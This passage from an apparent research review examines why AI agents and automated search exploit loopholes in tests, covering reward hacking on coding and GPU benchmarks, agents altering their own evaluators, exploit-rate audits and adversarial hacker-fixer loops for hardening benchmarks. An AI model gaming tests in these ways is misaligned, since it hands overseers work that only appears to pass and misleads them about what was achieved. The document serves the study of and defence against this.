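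In one experiment, a Lego roof rested on a single block in one corner, above a figurine. Participants got a dollar for making the roof stable, minus 10 cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar below it. Only 40 of 98 participants did so, but 60 of 99 did when the researchers also mentioned that removing pieces was free, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. The University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* reports that both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them. The reminder apparently made more people think of removing the block.

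By comparison, nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to removing functionality. The tests were weakest against this kind of change, which people are slow to consider. The developers who wrote the tests presumably didn't expect anyone to repair a feature by removing it, so they had little reason to test for that. If so, human priors helped to create the loophole as well as keeping human programmers from exploiting it.

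This is an analogy between two kinds of task, and the psychological effect is not universal. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) repeated the Lego task and a task of making patterns symmetrical with 55 adults in Sweden and the United States, in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*. They found no difference between adding and subtracting on patterns that didn't suggest a particular shape. Swedish adults subtracted more often than American ones. Professional programmers also fix some faults by deleting code.

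Priors can also carry faults from one design to the next. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, asked engineering students and professional engineers to design products such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Those who first saw a flawed example tended to copy its features, including ones the instructions had ruled out. Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and Other Types of Fixation*, found this effect in mechanical engineering students but no clear sign of it in industrial design students.

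Fixation narrows a search, so it should make strange exploits less likely, but the remaining candidates can still be wrong. An engineer who copies a standard design also copies any weakness that the standard test misses, and nobody will find the result strange enough to investigate. Human exploits that look like normal engineering may therefore be undercounted, whereas a pole that falls on its head attracts attention at once.

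The most direct evidence for priors remains Long and Rinard's experiment with Prophet, in which only the order of the candidates changed.

### Why agents trained on human work still exploit tests

AI agents learn from an enormous amount of human writing and code, but some still exploit tests often. This seems to count against the human priors explanation, though there are several possible replies.

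Evidence on adding and subtracting suggests that the models did pick up the relevant human habits. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to people and to GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI. In their first study, 57.0% of 588 human solutions and 70.7% of 680 GPT-4 solutions added something. When removing was the more efficient option, people added less often but GPT-4 added more often, so the model had acquired a stronger form of the human habit without people's ability to adjust it to the task.

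An agent with this habit should rarely exploit a test by deleting things, but it can still do so by adding them. The memorized compiler is an extreme example, and programs that add a special case for each visible test work the same way. Priors may therefore affect which loopholes an agent finds as well as how many. Agents don't need to learn these tricks separately, because human programmers also write lookup tables and special cases for legitimate reasons.

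Later training can also weaken what a model learned from people. Exploit rates were higher after reinforcement learning in the comparison of two DeepSeek models and in the four pairs tested by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, which suggests such weakening. This would explain why exploit rates differ between models with similar human data. It explains less well why most of the earlier models in those four pairs exploited tests even before reinforcement learning.

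The Volkswagen case also suggests that human priors may offer little protection against deliberate exploits. A language model, like an engineer, can read a test, identify what it leaves out and exploit that gap directly.

Human guidance doesn't necessarily remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that they say Claude Opus 4.6 built under continuous human supervision. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 standard test programs, all of them valid C. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in Zhao's benchmark and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that called a function with too many arguments.

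Fully autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, but this comparison makes the supervised compiler look better than it should, because half of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection its developers had used. The failure also looks more like an oversight than an exploit, since the tests didn't check whether the compiler rejected bad programs and apparently neither did the people supervising the work.

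### What people do when nobody can check

If inspection is what keeps people honest, they should exploit a test freely when nobody can catch them. Economists have tested this with a game in which each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, earning more money for higher numbers. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but if many people lie, the group reports more high numbers than chance would produce.

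Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If the die paid a dollar per point, payouts would average $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed a six. Giving up three-quarters of the difference would bring the average to about $4.10.

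This is evidence against the view that inspection is the only difference between people and programs. The only evaluation in these games is the participant's own report, and exploiting that takes no skill. An automated search would report a six every time. People mostly don't, so something other than the risk of individual detection restrains them. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

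The games suggest that individuals are fairly honest by default, but this may not carry over to engineering. Exploiting a loophole is easier to justify than lying about a number, because the design does pass the test as written. Participants in the games also decide alone, for small sums, with no employer waiting for the result. Their honesty may not survive in an organization that rewards dishonesty. At Volkswagen, a project depended on passing the test, and supervisors told engineers who objected to continue.

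Clear rules can also change the behavior of AI agents, which have no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit that each task allowed. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They fell almost to zero in a task about reaching a sales quota, but much less in programming tasks with a faulty test. The evaluator and the available solutions stayed the same, so the instruction caused the drop. But engineers can only write such an instruction for a loophole they already know about.

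The same researchers also tried letting models decline tasks that were impossible to complete properly, an option Volkswagen's engineers didn't have. In one task, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. When the instructions allowed models to skip any task they couldn't do, no model invented a summary in more than 7% of its runs. The option had less effect on programming tasks, and it generally helped models from OpenAI and xAI far more than others.

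### Review, rules and penalties

Engineering normally relies on formal inspection as well as people's honesty. Colleagues review designs, customers test products, and regulators approve them. Inspection can fail even when reviewers find the exploit, as at Volkswagen, where the managers who made the decision wanted to sell the engine. SPEC's reviewers had no commercial interest in Intel's compiler but still missed its shortcut.

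Reviewers seem to do better when they are independent and check something the designer hasn't prepared for. Road measurements were such a check for Volkswagen's cars, and KernelGuard may have been one for the GPU contests.

Letting a designer inspect its own work is less dependable. In their study of GPU routines, Zhao and colleagues had the agents check for signs of exploitation after every apparent improvement. This reduced the share of tasks with a misleading improvement from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of ten algorithm problems, the same procedure increased it from 44.1% to 64.8%. The agents still got their scores from the same visible tests, so exploiting a loophole could raise their scores even after a review had identified it.

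Organizers can also inspect the test before anyone uses it. *SWE-Marathon* used an AI agent to search for ways to cheat on each proposed task, fixed or replaced the weak tasks, and combined several kinds of checks in the final version. Agents still tried exploits, so in this case inspection removed the benefit of cheating without stopping the attempts.

Penalties are meant to deter people from trying to exploit loopholes in the first place. Small penalties may not be enough, since Cummins faced new claims about defeat devices after the 1998 settlement with truck engine makers. European diesel cars were much cleaner after Volkswagen's far larger penalties, but new road tests arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

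Personal liability might matter more than a fine on the company. In the United States, a licensed engineer takes legal responsibility for the plans of a building or bridge by sealing them, and can lose the license for negligence. Most states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products from licensing. Comparing how often the two groups exploit their tests would be useful, although buildings and manufactured products differ in many other ways, including how easily a customer can notice a fault.

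### How the factors combine

The model in the first section shows how human priors and inspection affect each other. Suppose that a company wants at most 10% of accepted patches to be wrong. Using the error rates from program repair, one can calculate how many of the wrong patches its inspectors would have to reject, assuming that they never reject a correct one:

| Repair system | Wrong patches for each correct one | Wrong patches that inspectors must reject |
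|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 21 | 99.5% |
| Prophet | 1.6 | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.28 | 60% |

The systems worked on different faults, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Ordinary inspection is enough for a system that draws on more human knowledge, but GenProg would need inspectors who almost never make a mistake. The language-model detector described earlier rejected only 87% of wrong patches.

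A stronger search, by contrast, increases the number of wrong patches per correct one. When Long and Rinard widened Prophet's search, that number roughly quadrupled. Inspectors would then have to reject 94% of the wrong patches to meet the 10% target, up from 76%, and the company would still end up with fewer repairs.

A search can also exploit loopholes in the inspection itself if it gets feedback on which solutions are rejected and can try again. Ofria's digital organisms got around his isolated test this way, and GPU contestants have the same opportunity whenever the detector rejects an entry. Inspecting only once, at the end, gives the search no such feedback.

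Better evaluators also help only when the searcher can do the task properly. Zhao and colleagues gave agents extra visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and held-out results shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agents couldn't satisfy all the requirements at once. Similarly, closing GenProg's loopholes led to no correct repairs.

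### Widespread exploitation without automated search

None of the three explanations accounts for every case in the table. Inspection can't account for Q\*bert, because players had an incentive to raise their scores and no inspector to stop them, yet they apparently missed the most valuable bug for decades. Human priors fit that case well. But neither priors nor search strength can account for Volkswagen, whose engineers understood the test and didn't need a long search to get around it.

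The human cases all had a fixed test and a large reward for passing it. Most also involved competitors under the same pressure. The phone makers and yacht designers needed no automated search, and their priors helped them find the loopholes.

Competition can also act as a slow search. Designers copy a winning yacht, change it a little and race again the next season, so an exploit can spread through a fleet even if nobody set out to find it. Europe's gap between official and real fuel consumption widened steadily, which looks more like the result of many small adjustments than of a single decision to cheat. An engineer who made one of those adjustments may have seen it as ordinary tuning.

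That gap grew much less in the United States, which suggests that how often people exploit loopholes depends heavily on how many a test leaves open and what a company gains by using them. An exploit rate measured in one market or on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the same people or programs would behave in a different market or on a different benchmark.

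## What this means for AI systems that design things

A company that uses AI to design parts or write code therefore has to measure its own exploit rate instead of relying on one from another study. Developers can measure it before they release a design system, and engineers who use the system can measure it on designs they have already accepted.

### How to estimate an exploit rate

An audit takes four steps:

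1. Write down what counts as an exploit before looking at any solutions. The definition should state the purpose of the test and whether the unit is a run, a task or an accepted solution.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted solutions. Choosing suspicious ones would inflate the rate. If one search produced many near-copies, include only one, because they probably share any exploit.
3. Judge each solution by a method that played no part in selecting it, such as new tests, a different simulator or measurements of a finished part.
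4. Report the number of exploits, the sample size and a confidence interval.

Suppose that auditors check 60 solutions and find no exploits. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)^60. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The auditors found no exploits in 60 designs, so they can say with 95% confidence only that the exploit rate is below about 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Among 2,000 accepted designs, the limit allows for as many as 97 exploits. If the auditors had found one exploit, the limit would be 7.7%.

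| Solutions audited, with no exploits found | Upper limit on the exploit rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the auditors recognize every exploit they see. If they miss half, the limit for 60 solutions doubles to about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about medicine, where a report of no side effects means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

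An AI judge makes large samples affordable, but its errors bias the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, which amounts to

true rate = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Here *f* is the share of solutions that the judge flags, *s* is the share of exploits it catches, and *a* is the share of honest solutions it wrongly flags. If a judge flags 10% of solutions, catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions, the corrected exploit rate is 6.7%. Auditors can estimate *s* and *a* from solutions that people have labeled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates can still be biased, or even rank two models in the wrong order. They also become very uncertain when *s* is close to *a*.

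The labeled solutions should come from the design process being audited. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behavior, points out that a checker's measured accuracy may no longer hold once a search optimizes against the checker.

### Why the top designs need their own audit

Suppose a search produces 1,000 accepted designs, and only the five highest-scoring ones are exploits. The exploit rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 60 designs would miss all five about 73% of the time. But if a company built only the top five designs, every design it built would be an exploit.

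*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measured how far a simulator's top-ranked design can fall short. Flynn scored 21,362 genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell respond to signals in a planned way, with a simple simulator and with more detailed ones. The simple simulator's top-ranked circuit also ranked first in the detailed simulator in only six of 72 comparisons. When the detailed simulator measured how much a circuit slows a cell's growth, which the simple one ignores, the simple simulator's top-ranked circuit typically placed at the 55th percentile, only slightly better than a circuit picked at random.

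These results suggest that re-scoring the faster simulator's top designs with the detailed one is a useful precaution that takes relatively little computing. Flynn used about a third of a fixed computing budget for this, which reduced the average shortfall from 0.305 to 0.016 on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores. Using the whole budget on the detailed simulator left a shortfall of 0.034, because it could test far fewer designs. These results aren't exploit rates, and the detailed scores are also calculated, from laboratory measurements of the circuits' parts.

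A learned correction was less reliable. Flynn trained a model to predict the fast simulator's error in estimating a circuit's signal quality. On randomly chosen designs, the model explained 52% to 97% of the variation in the error. On designs that an optimizer would favor, it explained 70% at best and was sometimes worse than guessing the average.

### Limiting the search

If search strength causes exploits, developers can stop the search earlier or give it less feedback. Flynn also had language models propose circuits. When the models saw the quickly computed score after each attempt and could revise the design, the average shortfall grew from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. When they only wrote more candidates for a program to choose from, the shortfall did not grow this way. Developers can also limit how far training changes a model, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) lists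 as an existing defense.

A shorter search also finds fewer good designs. In one of Flynn's comparisons, the design that the low-compute simulator ranked highest was in fact the best, and more search reduced the shortfall from 0.31 to 0.20. Limits on search also fail when an exploit is easy to find, as Kali's deletions were in program repair.

Flynn tried several more cautious scores, which penalized designs whose predicted performance was uncertain. Of the 608 selections made with these scores, 61 were better than the fast simulator's choice, 137 were worse, and the rest were the same.

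A more varied search has more chances to find a loophole, as the bacteria that mutated faster did. But a varied shortlist is safer, because its designs are less likely to share one exploit. This is true only if the designs work in different ways, which many of GenProg's patches did not.

### Writing down what engineers know

Developers can also supply human knowledge directly, as rules that a design must obey. The filters and robust formulations used in topology optimization do this for manufacturing. In *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*, Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chips that carry signals as light. Their agent checked each design against pass/fail rules before simulating it. One rule rejected features too narrow to manufacture, and another rejected regions with no electrical connection. The researchers work for Flexcompute, which sells the simulation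 software they used.

An AI system can break a rule that experts didn't think to write down. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned to hold superheated plasma in place inside a fusion reactor by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. The fix was simple once someone had noticed the problem. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new controller worked without them.

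A ranking learned from human work, like Prophet's, covers more than anyone could list as rules, but it needs many good examples. It can also rank an unusual correct answer low, as happened when the right repair was to delete code.

Engineers also contribute knowledge when they set up the simulation. When Kharel's agent tried to reproduce a published device, it calculated an electrical impedance of about 15 ohms for a part that should have had about 48. A human expert rebuilt that stage of the simulation, and the corrected version reproduced measurements of the real device. The agent then produced nine new designs, but these exist only in simulation.

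### Checking the result another way

More inspection is the most direct remedy, but design agents can sometimes alter the checks. Kharel's agent fixed three faults in its own simulation setup during one project and changed its objective halfway through another. These changes may all have been improvements, but an agent that can change its evaluator can also introduce a loophole. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), where agents adjusted simulations of granular material, the researchers recalculated every score with a script the agents had not modified and reran the accepted results. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes grading each submission from a coding agent in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own workspace couldn't affect its score.

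A second simulator can also show where the first is unreliable. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a few words, such as "a park bench", generates a shape, chooses the supports, loads and materials, and calculates how the object bends. Luo and colleagues solved 47 of their 50 cases again with conventional finite-element models. The calculated movements typically differed by about 5 to 7%, but by more than 10% for 14 objects. Most of those had thin walls, narrow gaps or small supports, so an engineer would know where to look more closely.

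However, both calculations used the supports and loads that the agent had chosen. If the agent had put the weight on the wrong part of the bench, both would have been wrong in the same way. Luo and colleagues had two panels of AI reviewers grade these choices. Both panels gave the supports and loads a high grade in only 24 of the 50 cases, and their grades overall showed only slight to fair agreement.

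Biswas, De and Islam (2026), in *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation*, similarly use two kinds of solver to check an optical part. But more simulation isn't always the best use of money. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) reports that agents designed working mechanisms substantially more often when they had tests organized around what the mechanism had to do than when they had only simulation tools.

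Physical tests are slower and more expensive, but they don't share a simulator's errors. *Versatile Sleeve-and-Bulk Fabrication of Inversely Designed Nanophotonic Structures* (2026) describes an optical device that, in simulation, delivers about 93% of the light to its target, compared with 68% for a conventional design. The researchers made three computer-optimized devices in one production run, and each reproduced the intended pattern with over 90% fidelity. This confirms the devices' shape, but confirming the 93% figure would require measuring how much light reaches the target.

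### Attacking the test before an agent does

A detector such as KernelGuard catches exploits as people and agents submit them. Organizers can also look for loopholes in advance, as those of *SWE-Marathon* did. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told AI models to cheat on 1,968 computer tasks and found that 323 of them (16%) were exploitable. They then automated the repairs with three AI agents:

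1. The attacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. The fixer changes the test to block the exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the program discards the change.

The loop repeats until the attacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. On a benchmark for GPU code, it reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero.

In October 2026, an overlapping team published an improved version. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved the scoring to a separate environment and then checked each repair against a collection of known honest solutions as well. Both teams tested the repairs on tasks from Terminal Bench with the same attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the tasks and the rules for counting a success differed:

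| Share of attempts that passed the test | Zhong and colleagues, 77 tasks | Zeng and colleagues, 102 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 39% before, 17% after | 23% before, 8% after |
| Attacks using known exploits | 50% before, 39% after | 23% before, 1% after |
| Honest attempts | 76% before, 65% after | 81% before, 79% after |

These attackers were told to cheat, so the figures measure how vulnerable the tests are, not how often agents exploit them in ordinary use. Hardening the tests also works less well against an attacker that can read the scoring code. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99% of such attacks before Zeng's repairs and 63% afterward.

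Some tests need a new design. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues cut the share of exploitable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%, but only where the basic design was sound. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task to erase a file securely. Secure erasure and ordinary deletion leave the same visible result, so the test can't distinguish them.

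### How tight the rules should be

A rule that blocks exploits can also block good work. In the GPU project, Zhong and colleagues saved time by checking repairs against a single reference solution instead of an AI solver. The final test stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt, because it blocked a standard function that the reference solution didn't use. After they had the fixer relax two defenses, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed. Ordinary tests can also be too strict. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

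Strict rules are a bigger problem when the goal is to discover something new. Dharna and colleagues describe how the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts. It looked for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn calculated that the available parts allowed at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program reached ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and nobody had applied to entanglement. If Krenn had written his nine-dimension limit into the program as a rule, it would have discarded its best result.

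Krenn's expert knowledge was wrong, but the fusion physicists were right about their coils, so it makes sense to forbid designs that could cause damage and to inspect designs that merely look impossible. Researchers inspected EC-star's short programs and NASA's antenna in this way.

Constraints can also lead to discoveries. Google DeepMind researchers used FunSearch, a system in which a language model evolves programs, to search for large sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. They noticed a symmetry in some of the best programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets. According to Dharna and colleagues, this led to the largest improvement in 20 years on one measure of the problem.

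Some researchers also value the exploits. Lehman and colleagues call them "unintended debugging" because they reveal simulator errors that would otherwise remain. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures, some exploited faults in the simulated physics. After he fixed the faults, others evolved legitimate ways to move. Dharna and colleagues are less optimistic about relying on such repairs, because they expect an arms race in which people can't inspect every exploit that more capable models find.

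Exploits are also more harmful in training than in an audit. Zeng and colleagues note that exploitable training tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior in language models. Developers who want to learn from exploits therefore have to catch them before training rewards them. Beam's developers used their extra judge for this.
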